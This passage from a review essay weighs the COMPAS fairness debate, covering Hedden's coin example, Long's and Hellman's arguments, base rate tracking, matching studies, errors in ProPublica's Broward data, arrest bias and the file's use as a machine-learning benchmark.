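The second model nearly equalized error rates by labelling almost nobody high risk. It classified 820 people correctly, compared with 803 if everyone had been labelled low risk. A county might have good reasons to release nearly everyone, but it would not need a risk score to do so. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed to isolate the effect of equalizing error rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai let that number fall sharply, so their result does not contradict the 7 percent estimate.

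Biased arrests do not explain the lost accuracy either. Among defendants who were not Black, the number of people rearrested despite a low-risk label rose from 124 to 171. The article's argument that police arrest Black people too readily gives no reason to discount those 47 extra errors.

They also tried a model meant to equalise error rates, and its results support their case better. It labelled 944 people correctly, only 8 fewer than the most accurate model in that run. But it too labelled far fewer people high risk, 219 instead of 431, and its error rates were still unequal. Among people with no new arrest, it labelled 8 percent of Black defendants and 3 percent of others high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it did not label 51 percent of Black defendants and 72 percent of others high risk.

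### What biased arrests would change

The central objection does not depend on these models, and it is more compatible with the single-threshold argument than either article suggests. Suppose police arrest every Black defendant who commits a new violent crime but only four in five of the white defendants who do. A white defendant with a 40 percent chance of rearrest then has a 50 percent chance of reoffending. If the weighing of costs and benefits behind the single-threshold argument favours detaining everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of reoffending, a judge using a score that predicts arrests would need two cutoffs, 50 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for white defendants.

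Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognised that poor data could understate white defendants' risk. Partly for that reason, they counted only violent crime, for which the racial mix of people arrested resembles the mix that victims report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think arrests for violence are also biased.

Even if Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right, equal error rates would not necessarily be the remedy. The right distance between the two cutoffs depends on how much more readily police arrest Black offenders, and it would match the distance that equalises false positive rates only by chance, because the latter depends on how risk is spread within each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. They argue that it does not reduce safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests, but they have no measure of offending to test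 whether a rule stays within that limit.

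## The coin thought experiment and the moral case for each measure

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness does not require equal error rates. If it did, a county might accept them even though they may reduce public safety. Hedden describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and shows that it meets only one of the eleven statistical criteria researchers had proposed, calibration. It fails the other ten, including equal error rates and predictive parity.

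### Coins in two rooms

Everyone in the example carries a coin labeled with its own chance of landing heads. Each person gets a coin at random and goes into one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do better, and this one ignores which room the person is in.

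Suppose room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 1 of the 8 labelled 0.125 land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 labelled 0.6 and 4 of the 10 labelled 0.4 land heads. The base rate is therefore 50 percent in both rooms. Each row of the table shows a quantity that one of the failed criteria would require to be equal in the two rooms.

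| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
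| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

These gaps arise because most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5 and are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to 0.5. The impossibility theorems do not explain the gaps, since the base rates are equal. This is the problem of inframarginality, in a setting where nobody can dispute the scores. Calibration holds because each score is the chance that the person's coin lands heads.

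One might object that a guess about a coin cannot be unfair to anybody, so the example proves little. Hedden answers that one could add prizes and penalties that depend on the prediction and the flip. Some people would then do better than others, but nobody would do worse because of their room.

### What the example proves

Every fair predictor must meet a necessary condition for fairness, so a single fair predictor that fails a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary. If the coin predictor is fair, then none of the ten criteria is necessary. Hedden adds that if the predictor is perfectly fair, failing the criteria is not even a small unfairness that other benefits might outweigh.

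The example undermines Northpointe's stated defence as much as ProPublica's complaint, because predictive parity is one of the ten measures it counts against. It does not undermine Flores and colleagues' version of the defence, which compares Black and white defendants at each score.

Hedden's argument does not show that COMPAS is fair. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, since a calibrated tool might still rely on race or a stand-in for it. Failing the other criteria can be evidence of such a fault. The argument also concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. A judge can use a fair prediction unjustly, and Hedden says that if a fair algorithm unavoidably harms a disadvantaged group, there can be good reason to change it or stop using it. But Hedden would rather address such harms through other policies where possible,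 as a city might pair a congestion charge with a tax cut for low earners instead of abandoning the charge.

The argument for calibration is that without it, the same score means a different chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so anyone reading the score has to take race into account. The coin thought experiment does not test this argument, because no score occurs in both rooms. It neither rules out calibration as a requirement of fairness nor shows that it is one.

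Hedden also describes a case in which calibration conflicts with ignoring group membership. The coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a 0.1 coin and everyone in room B a 0.3 coin. The only calibrated predictor uses the room. Hedden would rather give up blindness to the group than calibration, which is awkward for anyone who defends COMPAS as both calibrated and blind to group membership.

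The paper gives too little attention to the random assignment. If 40 people were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance that room A would get exactly the people in the example is about one in 138 billion. Less extreme splits would also violate the criteria, which require exact equality, so the logic is sound. But the gaps between the rooms would tend to shrink as the rooms grew. Among the thousands of defendants in Broward County, a gap of more than 20 points in false positive rates cannot be due to chance. Race must be connected somehow with the information used to produce the scores, and the example excludes any such connection by design.

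### Filbert's complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues directly against equal false positive rates, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each section has 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2. If a B counts as a positive, the false positive rates are 10 percent in section 1 and 40 percent in section 2.

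Filbert, who wrote an A paper in section 2 and got a B, complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long replies that the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there, and that a B would have had the same 20 percent chance of being wrong. The higher false positive rate in section 2 gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long concludes that it also gives him no grounds to call his treatment unfair, though he can still complain that his grade is wrong.

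The numbers do not quite fit the argument, because 90 percent of the As in section 1 are correct but only 60 percent of those in section 2, so the grades as a whole are not calibrated. The example can easily be fixed by putting 90 students in each section and making As and Bs both correct 80 percent of the time. The false positive rates would then be 7 and 47 percent, and Long could give the same reply.

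A more serious difficulty is that the reply moves Filbert to another section without changing his paper, whereas a defendant's record might have been different if he were of another race. If police would have stopped a Black defendant less often had he been white, he might have a shorter arrest record and a lower score, which is a good reason to prefer being in the other group. Long could answer that this is a complaint about biased records, and that a difference in false positive rates is at most a symptom of them. That seems right, but false positive rates are still worth checking for that symptom.

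Long's case for calibration is more practical than Hedden's. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60 percent chance for Black defendants, and a judge who did not know this detained everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score would have a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance for a white defendant. The judge would in effect be applying a lower threshold of risk to Black defendants. Long accepts different thresholds when detention harms one group more, and thinks there are many reasons to believe it harms Black defendants more. But the gap between the thresholds should then depend on the difference in harm, which base rates don't measure.

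In another of Long's examples, a county gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while equally risky white defendants were paid. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, the county would have some reason of fairness to do this, but it plainly has none.

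Long suggests that equal rates seem obviously fair because people are thinking of cases without uncertainty. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip and 30 of them must stay behind, a lottery for the places should give men and women the same chance. A judge cannot hold such a lottery among harmless defendants, because she does not know which defendants are harmless.

### Belief, action and the ratio of errors

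In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a variation on ProPublica's measure. She first distinguishes what to believe from what to do. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, because a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages. Hellman argues that equal predictive value concerns how far a judge should believe a score, whereas fairness usually concerns how people are treated, which depends on the kinds of mistakes they suffer.

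Hellman's measure, error ratio parity, compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. The ratio is meant to reflect how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts, following the English jurist William Blackstone, would rather free ten guilty people than punish one innocent person. On ProPublica's counts, the ratio for COMPAS is 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. It looks as though missing a dangerous defendant counts as the worse mistake when the defendant is Black, and wrongly accusing one counts as the worse mistake when the defendant is white. Hellman argues that a decision-maker should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen" by weighing the mistakes differently for each race.

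Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. The ratios in the coin example are 3 and 1, even though the predictor uses the same cutoff in both rooms. An unequal ratio therefore does not prove unfairness, but she treats it as a reason for suspicion when the group with more false positives has been mistreated in the past.

The data may be wrong, for instance because police arrest Black offenders more readily. Even when the data are right, using them can still lead to what Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose that people who left school early reoffend more often, and that many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. Using schooling to predict reoffending then means treating these defendants worse because of an earlier wrong done to them. The coin thought experiment doesn't raise this problem, because nobody in it got a bad coin through injustice.

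Hellman's best argument is the one about compounding injustice, and it doesn't depend on the error ratio. A tool could compound an injustice even if its error ratios were equal across groups, and the ratios could also differ without any injustice. The ratio is useful mainly because it shows how many people bear the consequences.

Hellman's separation of belief from action is less convincing. What a judge should do depends on both the probability and the stakes, so a score that overstates one group's risk leads to worse treatment of that group, as Long's example shows. Hellman argues against predictive value with the example of an exam that measures men's knowledge less reliably than women's. She says this need not be unfair to men, because the errors might raise their grades. But this shows only that the direction of the errors matters, and that direction is known when a miscalibrated score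 overstates Black defendants' risk.

Hellman also rejects the argument that releasing riskier Black defendants would mostly endanger Black residents. If an exam unfairly gave low grades to well-prepared men, and less skilled men who never took it then found jobs more easily, their gain would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. She argues that, similarly, safer streets for other Black residents cannot make up for unfairness to the Black defendants whom COMPAS scores. This reply is reasonable if the scores are unfair to begin with, which is the point in dispute.

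As a remedy, she proposes letting algorithms use race to decide which other facts count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones. She thinks American law may allow this, though it would not allow a separate cutoff for each race. In Broward the gain might be small, since adding race did not improve Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model of violent rearrest.

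### People are not coins

Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, is partly a social construction, has been a basis of oppression and affects how people behave. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper that draws a different contrast. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a recidivism tool's prediction about a person is based on what similar people did in the past. According to the paper, predictions based on other people's behaviour may have to meet fairness criteria that coin predictions do not.

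The objection shows that the conclusion about the coins cannot be applied directly to COMPAS. But it does not answer Hedden's second version of the example, which also counts against the ten criteria. In that version, a calibrated tool of any kind predicts reoffending from the records of other people, and defendants are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, but the tool does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Neither version covers a group whose members have different records because of how others have treated the group. A defender of error-rate balance could say that the criterion applies only to such groups, but would then need to explain why equal error rates are the right response to that treatment.

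Calibration also has critics. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The first claim is doubtful, because a lack of calibration counts as a sign of bias under the test that Flores and colleagues borrowed from employment testing.

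### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that weak calibration is not a strict enough standard. It requires people with the same score to reoffend equally often in both groups, but it does not require the score to match that rate. Eva instead proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies this standard to the Broward dispute.

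An invented example shows the problem it is meant to address. Suppose that in both groups, 40 percent of people with a score of 0.1 reoffend, and 50 percent of people with a score of 0.9. The scores are weakly calibrated. If four fifths of one group and one fifth of the other score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.1, the base rates are 48 and 42 percent, a difference of 6 points, but the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, a difference of 48 points.

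This is a good objection to weak calibration, which Hedden suggests may be all that fairness requires. It does not apply to full calibration, because when scores match the actual rates, each group's average score equals its base rate, and base rate tracking follows. The coin predictor passes, with an average score of 0.5 in each room. Base rate tracking also does not detect the trick that Corbett-Davies and colleagues described, in which someone discards useful information about one group, because the resulting scores can still be fully calibrated. Like calibration, it conflicts with equal error rates, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*.

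For COMPAS, the answer depends on how one turns ranks into numbers. If a higher-risk label counts as 1 and a low-risk label as 0, the averages for Black and white defendants differ by 24 points, twice the 12-point difference in base rates. If each label instead counts as the reoffending rate among everyone who received it (62 percent for higher risk, 32 percent for low risk), the averages differ by only 7 points. COMPAS appears to exaggerate the racial difference under the first method, which has the same weakness as ProPublica's comparison of labels with reoffenders. Under the second, more sensible method, it appears to understate the difference. A judge who took "higher risk" to mean certain reoffending would still reintroduce the problem Eva describes.

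### Comparing like with like

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria (Beigang, 2023)*, Fabian Beigang tries to remove the conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity by changing which people the two measures compare. Beigang uses matching, which pairs members of the two groups who are alike in relevant respects and leaves out the rest.

In the example of inframarginality, a single cutoff gave groups A and B false positive rates of 33 and 11 percent. If the comparison includes only 40 people with a 60 percent risk and 100 people with a 20 percent risk from each group, both groups have a false positive rate of 17 percent and a predictive value of 60 percent.

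Matching removes the part of the gap that comes from inframarginality, as a test for bias should. But in the coin example, no coin in room A matches one in room B, so the modified criteria cannot be applied. Matching also requires someone to choose which respects are relevant. Matching people by their number of arrests assumes that an arrest means the same thing for both races. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black and a white defendant with three arrests each are not comparable.

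Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on COMPAS data from Broward in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. From 8,732 records, they built 1,000 pairs, each with one Black and one white defendant of the same sex and age, with the same charge and number of prior convictions.

| Gap between Black and white defendants | All records | Matched pairs |
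|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22 points | 8 points |
| False negative rate | 20 points | 6 points |
| Predictive value | 5 points | 3 points |

Most of the gap in error rates disappeared, as one would expect if much of it came from differences in age and criminal record. The remaining 8 points might reflect COMPAS's other inputs, such as criminal associates, or differences in reoffending between the matched people. People under 25 also make up 38 percent of the matched sample, compared with 21 percent of all the records, and some records appear in the sample up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce its own biases.

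### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that the trouble with these measures comes from misunderstanding what they are. Auditors typically treat a criterion as necessary for fairness, and developers treat it as sufficient. Fleisher would treat the criteria as evidence. Hedden accepts that the ten failed criteria can serve as evidence, and Hellman treats her error ratio as evidence, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole debate is misguided.

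ProPublica's finding is weak evidence against the score itself, because the difference in base rates would probably produce a gap in this direction even if the score were fair. It is better evidence that the two groups' lives or records differ in some way, and a reason to find out how.

### What each side must assume about Broward

Those who defend COMPAS as calibrated must assume that arrests capture reoffending about equally well for both races. Long admits that this is doubtful, and that if it is false, COMPAS is miscalibrated as a measure of crime. Nobody knows how much detection differs by race in Broward, but a modest difference would matter a great deal. Suppose police caught every Black reoffender but only 77 percent of white reoffenders, regardless of their scores. The true base rates would then be equal, at 51 percent. Of the white defendants labelled higher risk, 77 percent would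 have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants. The false positive rates would be 16 percent for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants. COMPAS would therefore fail both sides' tests, and differing base rates could not explain why.

They must also assume that Northpointe did not leave out information that would have separated safer Black defendants from riskier ones. To defend a single cutoff as well as the scores, they must assume that needless detention harms Black and white defendants equally.

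Defenders of error-rate balance rely on the same arrest data, because they count everyone without a new arrest as someone who did not reoffend. They must also assume that the gap in error rates comes from some wrong and not merely from a different mix of risks. Hellman's argument from past injustice is plausible for an American county, but ProPublica's files lack the data on schooling, housing or local policing needed to show how much of the difference in base rates past injustice explains.

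Their complaint also requires that the higher-risk label hurt the people who got it. If judges ignored the scores, as the judge in Brisha Borden's case said he had done for a couple of years, a false positive did the defendant little harm. If the label led to drug treatment that someone wanted, it may even have helped them, and equalising the rates could then have meant offering less treatment to Black defendants.

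## Errors and gaps in the Broward County data

Both sides of the dispute and most later researchers relied on the data ProPublica published in 2016. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of his job, sorted the people in the two-year file by the date COMPAS scored them. He found that the file contained too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 percent. The correct figure is about 36.2 percent.

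### How 998 extra reoffenders got into the file

ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters kept people scored after 1 April 2014 if they had a new arrest, but dropped those who had none. As a result, all 998 people in the file whom COMPAS scored after that date are reoffenders.

Removing them leaves 6,216 people, of whom 2,253, or 36.2 percent, reoffended. Barenstein checked this rate by moving the cutoff back to 15 January 2014, to allow for time in custody, and got 36.3 percent. A survival analysis of 10,331 people, which follows everyone for as long as the records allow, gave 34 percent. ProPublica's Cox model also used everyone's full follow-up time, so it does not have this problem.

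Some of the published figures change a good deal and others barely move:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Reoffended, of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffended, of those labelled low risk | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

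The correction removes only people who reoffended, so the false positive rate stays the same. The false negative rate hardly changes because the 998 people removed had similar scores to the other reoffenders (62 percent had a higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent). The predictive values fall with the base rate.

Correcting ProPublica's error therefore leaves its main finding intact but slightly weakens Northpointe's defence. Barenstein's results imply a gap of about 6 percentage points in predictive value between Black and white defendants labelled higher risk, up from 4. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The gap still runs in the opposite direction from the bias that ProPublica alleged. In the corrected data, the higher-risk label was wrong for slightly more than half of the white defendants who received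 it.

The correction also changes the result of Chouldechova's formula. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the Black false positive rate would have to be 1.73 times the white rate, up from 1.63 times before the correction. Differing base rates can thus account for somewhat more of the actual ratio of 1.91.

Northpointe and the criminologists who defended it in *Federal Probation* reanalysed the file without noticing the error, so their reoffending rates are too high as well. Barenstein lists some smaller faults. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the day of scoring, which makes people look roughly one to three years older than they were, so a 23-year-old could end up in the 25-to-45 group. The reporters also left out the last 756 people on the original list, for no stated reason. The county's records would probably not show arrests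 outside Florida.

### What an arrest measures

Even error-free arrest data would be an imperfect measure of crime. People who distrust arrest data usually assume, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do, that police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones. Ample evidence supports this for drug and traffic offences, where the number of arrests depends heavily on where officers look. For violent crime, however, the largest study here suggests the opposite.

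*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
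| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Most of the gap comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

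Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, as most victims of Black offenders are. Or residents who distrust the police after years of heavy-handed policing may be less willing to help find a suspect. The FBI data cannot separate the two explanations because they contain almost no information on whether witnesses cooperated.

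When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each incident and the characteristics of the police agency, the odds of arrest were only 3 to 4 percent higher for white offenders in assaults, but still 27 percent higher in robberies. The odds did not clearly differ for murder or rape. These estimates are uncertain because they changed depending on which kinds of incident were included. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this weakened or reversed when the victim was Black.

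The study cannot be used to correct the Broward County data. Florida is not among its 16 states, and its data cover only crimes that the police knew about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Police also recorded most Hispanic people as white. But the results make it unsafe to assume that arrests always exaggerate Black defendants' offending. Arrests may exaggerate it for drug offences and understate it for assaults, and the general COMPAS score counts both kinds of offence.

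Corbett-Davies and colleagues trusted arrests for violence partly because the racial mix of the people arrested resembles that of the offenders victims describe. Fogliato and colleagues accept the match but point out that it is a national average, which can hold even if the chance of arrest varies widely between cities and between offences.

### How a score can look calibrated when it is not

Suppose a risk tool gives the same score to 100 people in Memphis and 100 in Nashville, and police later arrest 13 people from each group for simple assault. Judged by arrests, the score is perfectly calibrated between the cities. But at the arrest rates above, 13 arrests would correspond to 50 people who committed an assault in Memphis and only 24 in Nashville, so the same score would mean about twice the risk in Memphis.

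Memphis has a much larger share of Black offenders, so a statewide tool with this fault would tend to understate the risk of assault more for Black defendants than for white ones. If the outcome were drug possession and police searched Black neighbourhoods more often, the tool would instead overstate the risk for Black defendants relative to white ones.

The example assumes that each person commits one assault. People who offend repeatedly have more chances to be caught, which narrows the difference. If each assault carried the same independent risk of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest after three assaults would be about 60 percent in Memphis and 90 percent in Nashville.

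A calibration check cannot detect this kind of error if it uses the same arrests to measure reoffending. In Broward, Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates, which is good evidence that a score meant the same chance of arrest for both groups. This shows that a score meant the same chance of reoffending only if police caught reoffenders in both groups equally often.

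### Who gets the chance to be rearrested

In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), an article about how computer scientists use data from risk tools, Bao, Zhou and colleagues identify detention as a source of error in such data, because the outcome is known only for people the courts release.

ProPublica's requirement of two years at liberty for people with no new arrest partly deals with this, but it removes people who served long terms for the original offence, unless they were arrested again. Barenstein found that, among people with no new arrest, about nine in ten of those scored in 2013 had two full years at liberty, compared with about seven in ten of those scored just before April 2014.

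The missing people are unlikely to be typical, and their absence can distort a test of calibration. Suppose that two groups each have 100 people with a score of 8. In each group, 50 people have a 40 percent risk of reoffending and 50 have an 80 percent risk. If everyone went free, 60 percent of each group would reoffend, so the score is calibrated. But if judges jail the riskier half of the first group and nobody in the second, 40 percent of those who remain free in the first group will reoffend, compared with 60 percent in the second. The score will then look biased against the first group. With different numbers, detention could also hide a real bias.

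Nobody has measured the size of this effect in the Broward data. It should be smaller than in a study that follows people only until their trial, because ProPublica could follow many of the detained defendants after their release.

ProPublica's two-year follow-up often runs well past the end of a defendant's case, as Bao and colleagues note. A judge setting bail needs to know what the defendant might do before the case ends, and American courts accept few reasons for detention beyond preventing flight and violent crime. In the two-year measure, a minor arrest 20 months after scoring counts as much as a violent one the week after scoring.

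### The causal objection to both measures

If race unfairly affects who gets arrested, a tool could satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards and still be unfair. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) make this argument in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, using diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects.

In the opening example, a college admits fewer women than men. Gender might affect admission directly because staff prefer men with the same qualifications, which is plainly unfair. It might also affect admission indirectly, because women apply more often to departments that reject more people. Whether this indirect effect is fair depends on why women choose those departments and why the departments reject so many applicants. The admissions figures alone may not be enough to tell.

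For COMPAS, Chiappa and Isaac draw two paths from race to rearrest. One runs through neighbourhood, because police concentrate patrols and stops in a few areas where many residents are poor and not white. The other runs through prior arrests, which the same patrols affect. Chiappa and Isaac regard both paths as at least partly unfair.

Error-rate balance and calibration both compare predictions with outcomes, without accounting for how the outcomes came about. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would pass both tests, because its error rates would be zero for both races and every label would mean the same thing for both. It would also reproduce any unfairness in whom the police arrest. Chiappa and Isaac conclude that both measures are inappropriate for COMPAS and that the conflict between them is therefore irrelevant.

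The argument about the perfect tool is sound, and it adds a point missing from the impossibility proofs. But the conclusion about COMPAS depends on the diagram, which Chiappa and Isaac offer only as a possible one. They do not estimate how much of the 12-point difference in base rates comes through the paths they call unfair. Evidence from Fogliato and colleagues also suggests that the explanation based on patrols fits drug offences better than assaults.

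The word "unfair" here covers both problems that Hellman distinguished, wrong data and accurate data that reflect past injustice. Better measurement could fix only the wrong data. A judge concerned about public safety has reason to discount a score based on wrong data, but may have no such reason if the data are accurate.

### What the data can say about causes

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, studied how much the Broward data show about the causes of the scores. They drew a causal diagram using some background assumptions and an algorithm that tests for statistical independence between variables. They then generated thousands of models that fit both the diagram and the data, and reported the range of answers these models produced.

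They divided the effect of race on the chance of scoring above 5 into three parts. A direct effect would mean race itself changes the score. An indirect effect would work through something race influences, such as a criminal record. They call an effect spurious when a hidden factor, such as where a person lives, is linked to both race and the score.

For race, the direct and indirect effects were zero because the diagram contained no causal path from race to the score. The spurious effect, between 23 and 28 percentage points, was therefore just the raw difference between Black defendants and everyone else, which was 25 points. For age and sex, most of the ranges were too wide to be useful. For example, the direct effect of being over 30 could have been anything from almost zero to a 24-point reduction in the chance of a high score.

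The zeros follow from a diagram in which race does not affect even a person's criminal record, so they are not a finding about COMPAS. Chiappa and Isaac consider that path from race to criminal record unfair. To draw the diagram, Rho and colleagues reduced each variable to two values, such as whether a person had more than two prior offences, which discards a lot of information. They do not conclude from the zeros that COMPAS is fair. They argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should count as unfair when nobody knows everything that causes it.

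Cofone and Khern-am-nuai had reported from other Broward data that race does cause higher scores. The two teams reached opposite conclusions largely because they made different causal assumptions, and the county's records cannot show which are right.

### The file as a benchmark

Computer scientists use ProPublica's file as a benchmark, a standard dataset for comparing new methods with older ones. Few of the researchers who use it are studying Broward County. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for making predictions fairer, found COMPAS data in 166 of 324 publications, or 51 percent. Only Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, was more common.

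Bao and colleagues argue that the file is a poor benchmark because its outcomes are unreliable. It records arrests rather than offenses, and follow-up was unequal for people who were and were not arrested again. The racial categories are also doubtful. The file treats Hispanic as a race, and a study of other criminal justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they listed as Black.

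The input data is also flawed. Bao and colleagues cite Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests revealed almost nothing about a Black man, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. Three arrests on a white man's record suggested that he was really bad news. A method that treats the two records as equal therefore misinterprets the data it uses to make predictions.

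Bao and colleagues' larger complaint is about what researchers claim. When a paper reports that a new method removed most of the racial gap in the COMPAS data, readers may take this as progress towards fairer courts, even though nobody has shown that the method would change any judge's decision or that the gap it removed was the one that mattered. Bao and colleagues doubt that a useful and ethical benchmark for something like the criminal justice system can exist.

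Other researchers know of the criticism but have mostly kept using the file. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between measures of fairness, sets out the objections at length but uses the file anyway, to compare its results with those of an earlier method. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. That is a reasonable use, but the file is hard to retire because each new paper that uses it adds another result for later researchers to compare with their own.

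*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still ranks COMPAS third among the datasets in the studies it reviewed, with 30 uses, behind Adult (48) and a German credit dataset (37). The two surveys cover different literatures, so the drop from second to third need not mean that interest is fading. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses seven other datasets for its main results and COMPAS only for additional experiments in an appendix.

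*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on data like these can have radically different error rates for each group, depending on chance features of the training. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates on the COMPAS data to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, with accuracy as good as the best available. When a paper compares only one or two models on this file, an apparent improvement in fairness may therefore be due to chance. These results do not apply to the scores that Broward defendants actually received.

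### Does COMPAS predict rearrest or youth?

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) acknowledges many of these faults but uses the file to demonstrate a new test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something else. Psychologists require this of their questionnaires. For example, a questionnaire meant to detect depression should not be better at detecting anxiety.

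Coston compared how well COMPAS deciles predict a new arrest within two years with how well they predict whether a defendant is under 25 and, separately, whether a defendant is Black. For each of the three, Coston used part of the data to convert the deciles into probabilities, then measured how far off those probabilities were for other people. Coston assumed by default that COMPAS predicts youth, or race, at least as well as rearrest, and would reject that assumption only if the evidence against it was strong.

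The evidence was not strong enough to show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts whether someone is under 25 or Black. The p-value was about 1.00 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the 0.025 threshold. Coston stresses that this is inconclusive, because failing to show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better does not prove that it doesn't. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

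The result for age is even less informative than Coston suggests, because being under 25 is much less common in the file than being rearrested. About 21 percent of defendants are under 25, so giving every defendant a 21 percent chance of being under 25, without using COMPAS, produces a mean squared error of about 0.17. Predictions of rearrest based on the two COMPAS labels have an error of about 0.23. COMPAS could therefore fail this test even if its scores contained no information about age. Coston's conversion to probabilities makes the predictions right on average, but a low error is still easier to achieve for the rarer outcome.

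The comparison with race is fairer because about half the defendants are Black and a little under half had a new arrest. The result of that comparison fell just short of the threshold.

The regression by Flores and colleagues had already shown that the COMPAS score still predicts rearrest once age is taken into account. This is more direct evidence that COMPAS does more than identify young people.

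## COMPAS against untrained people and simple formulas

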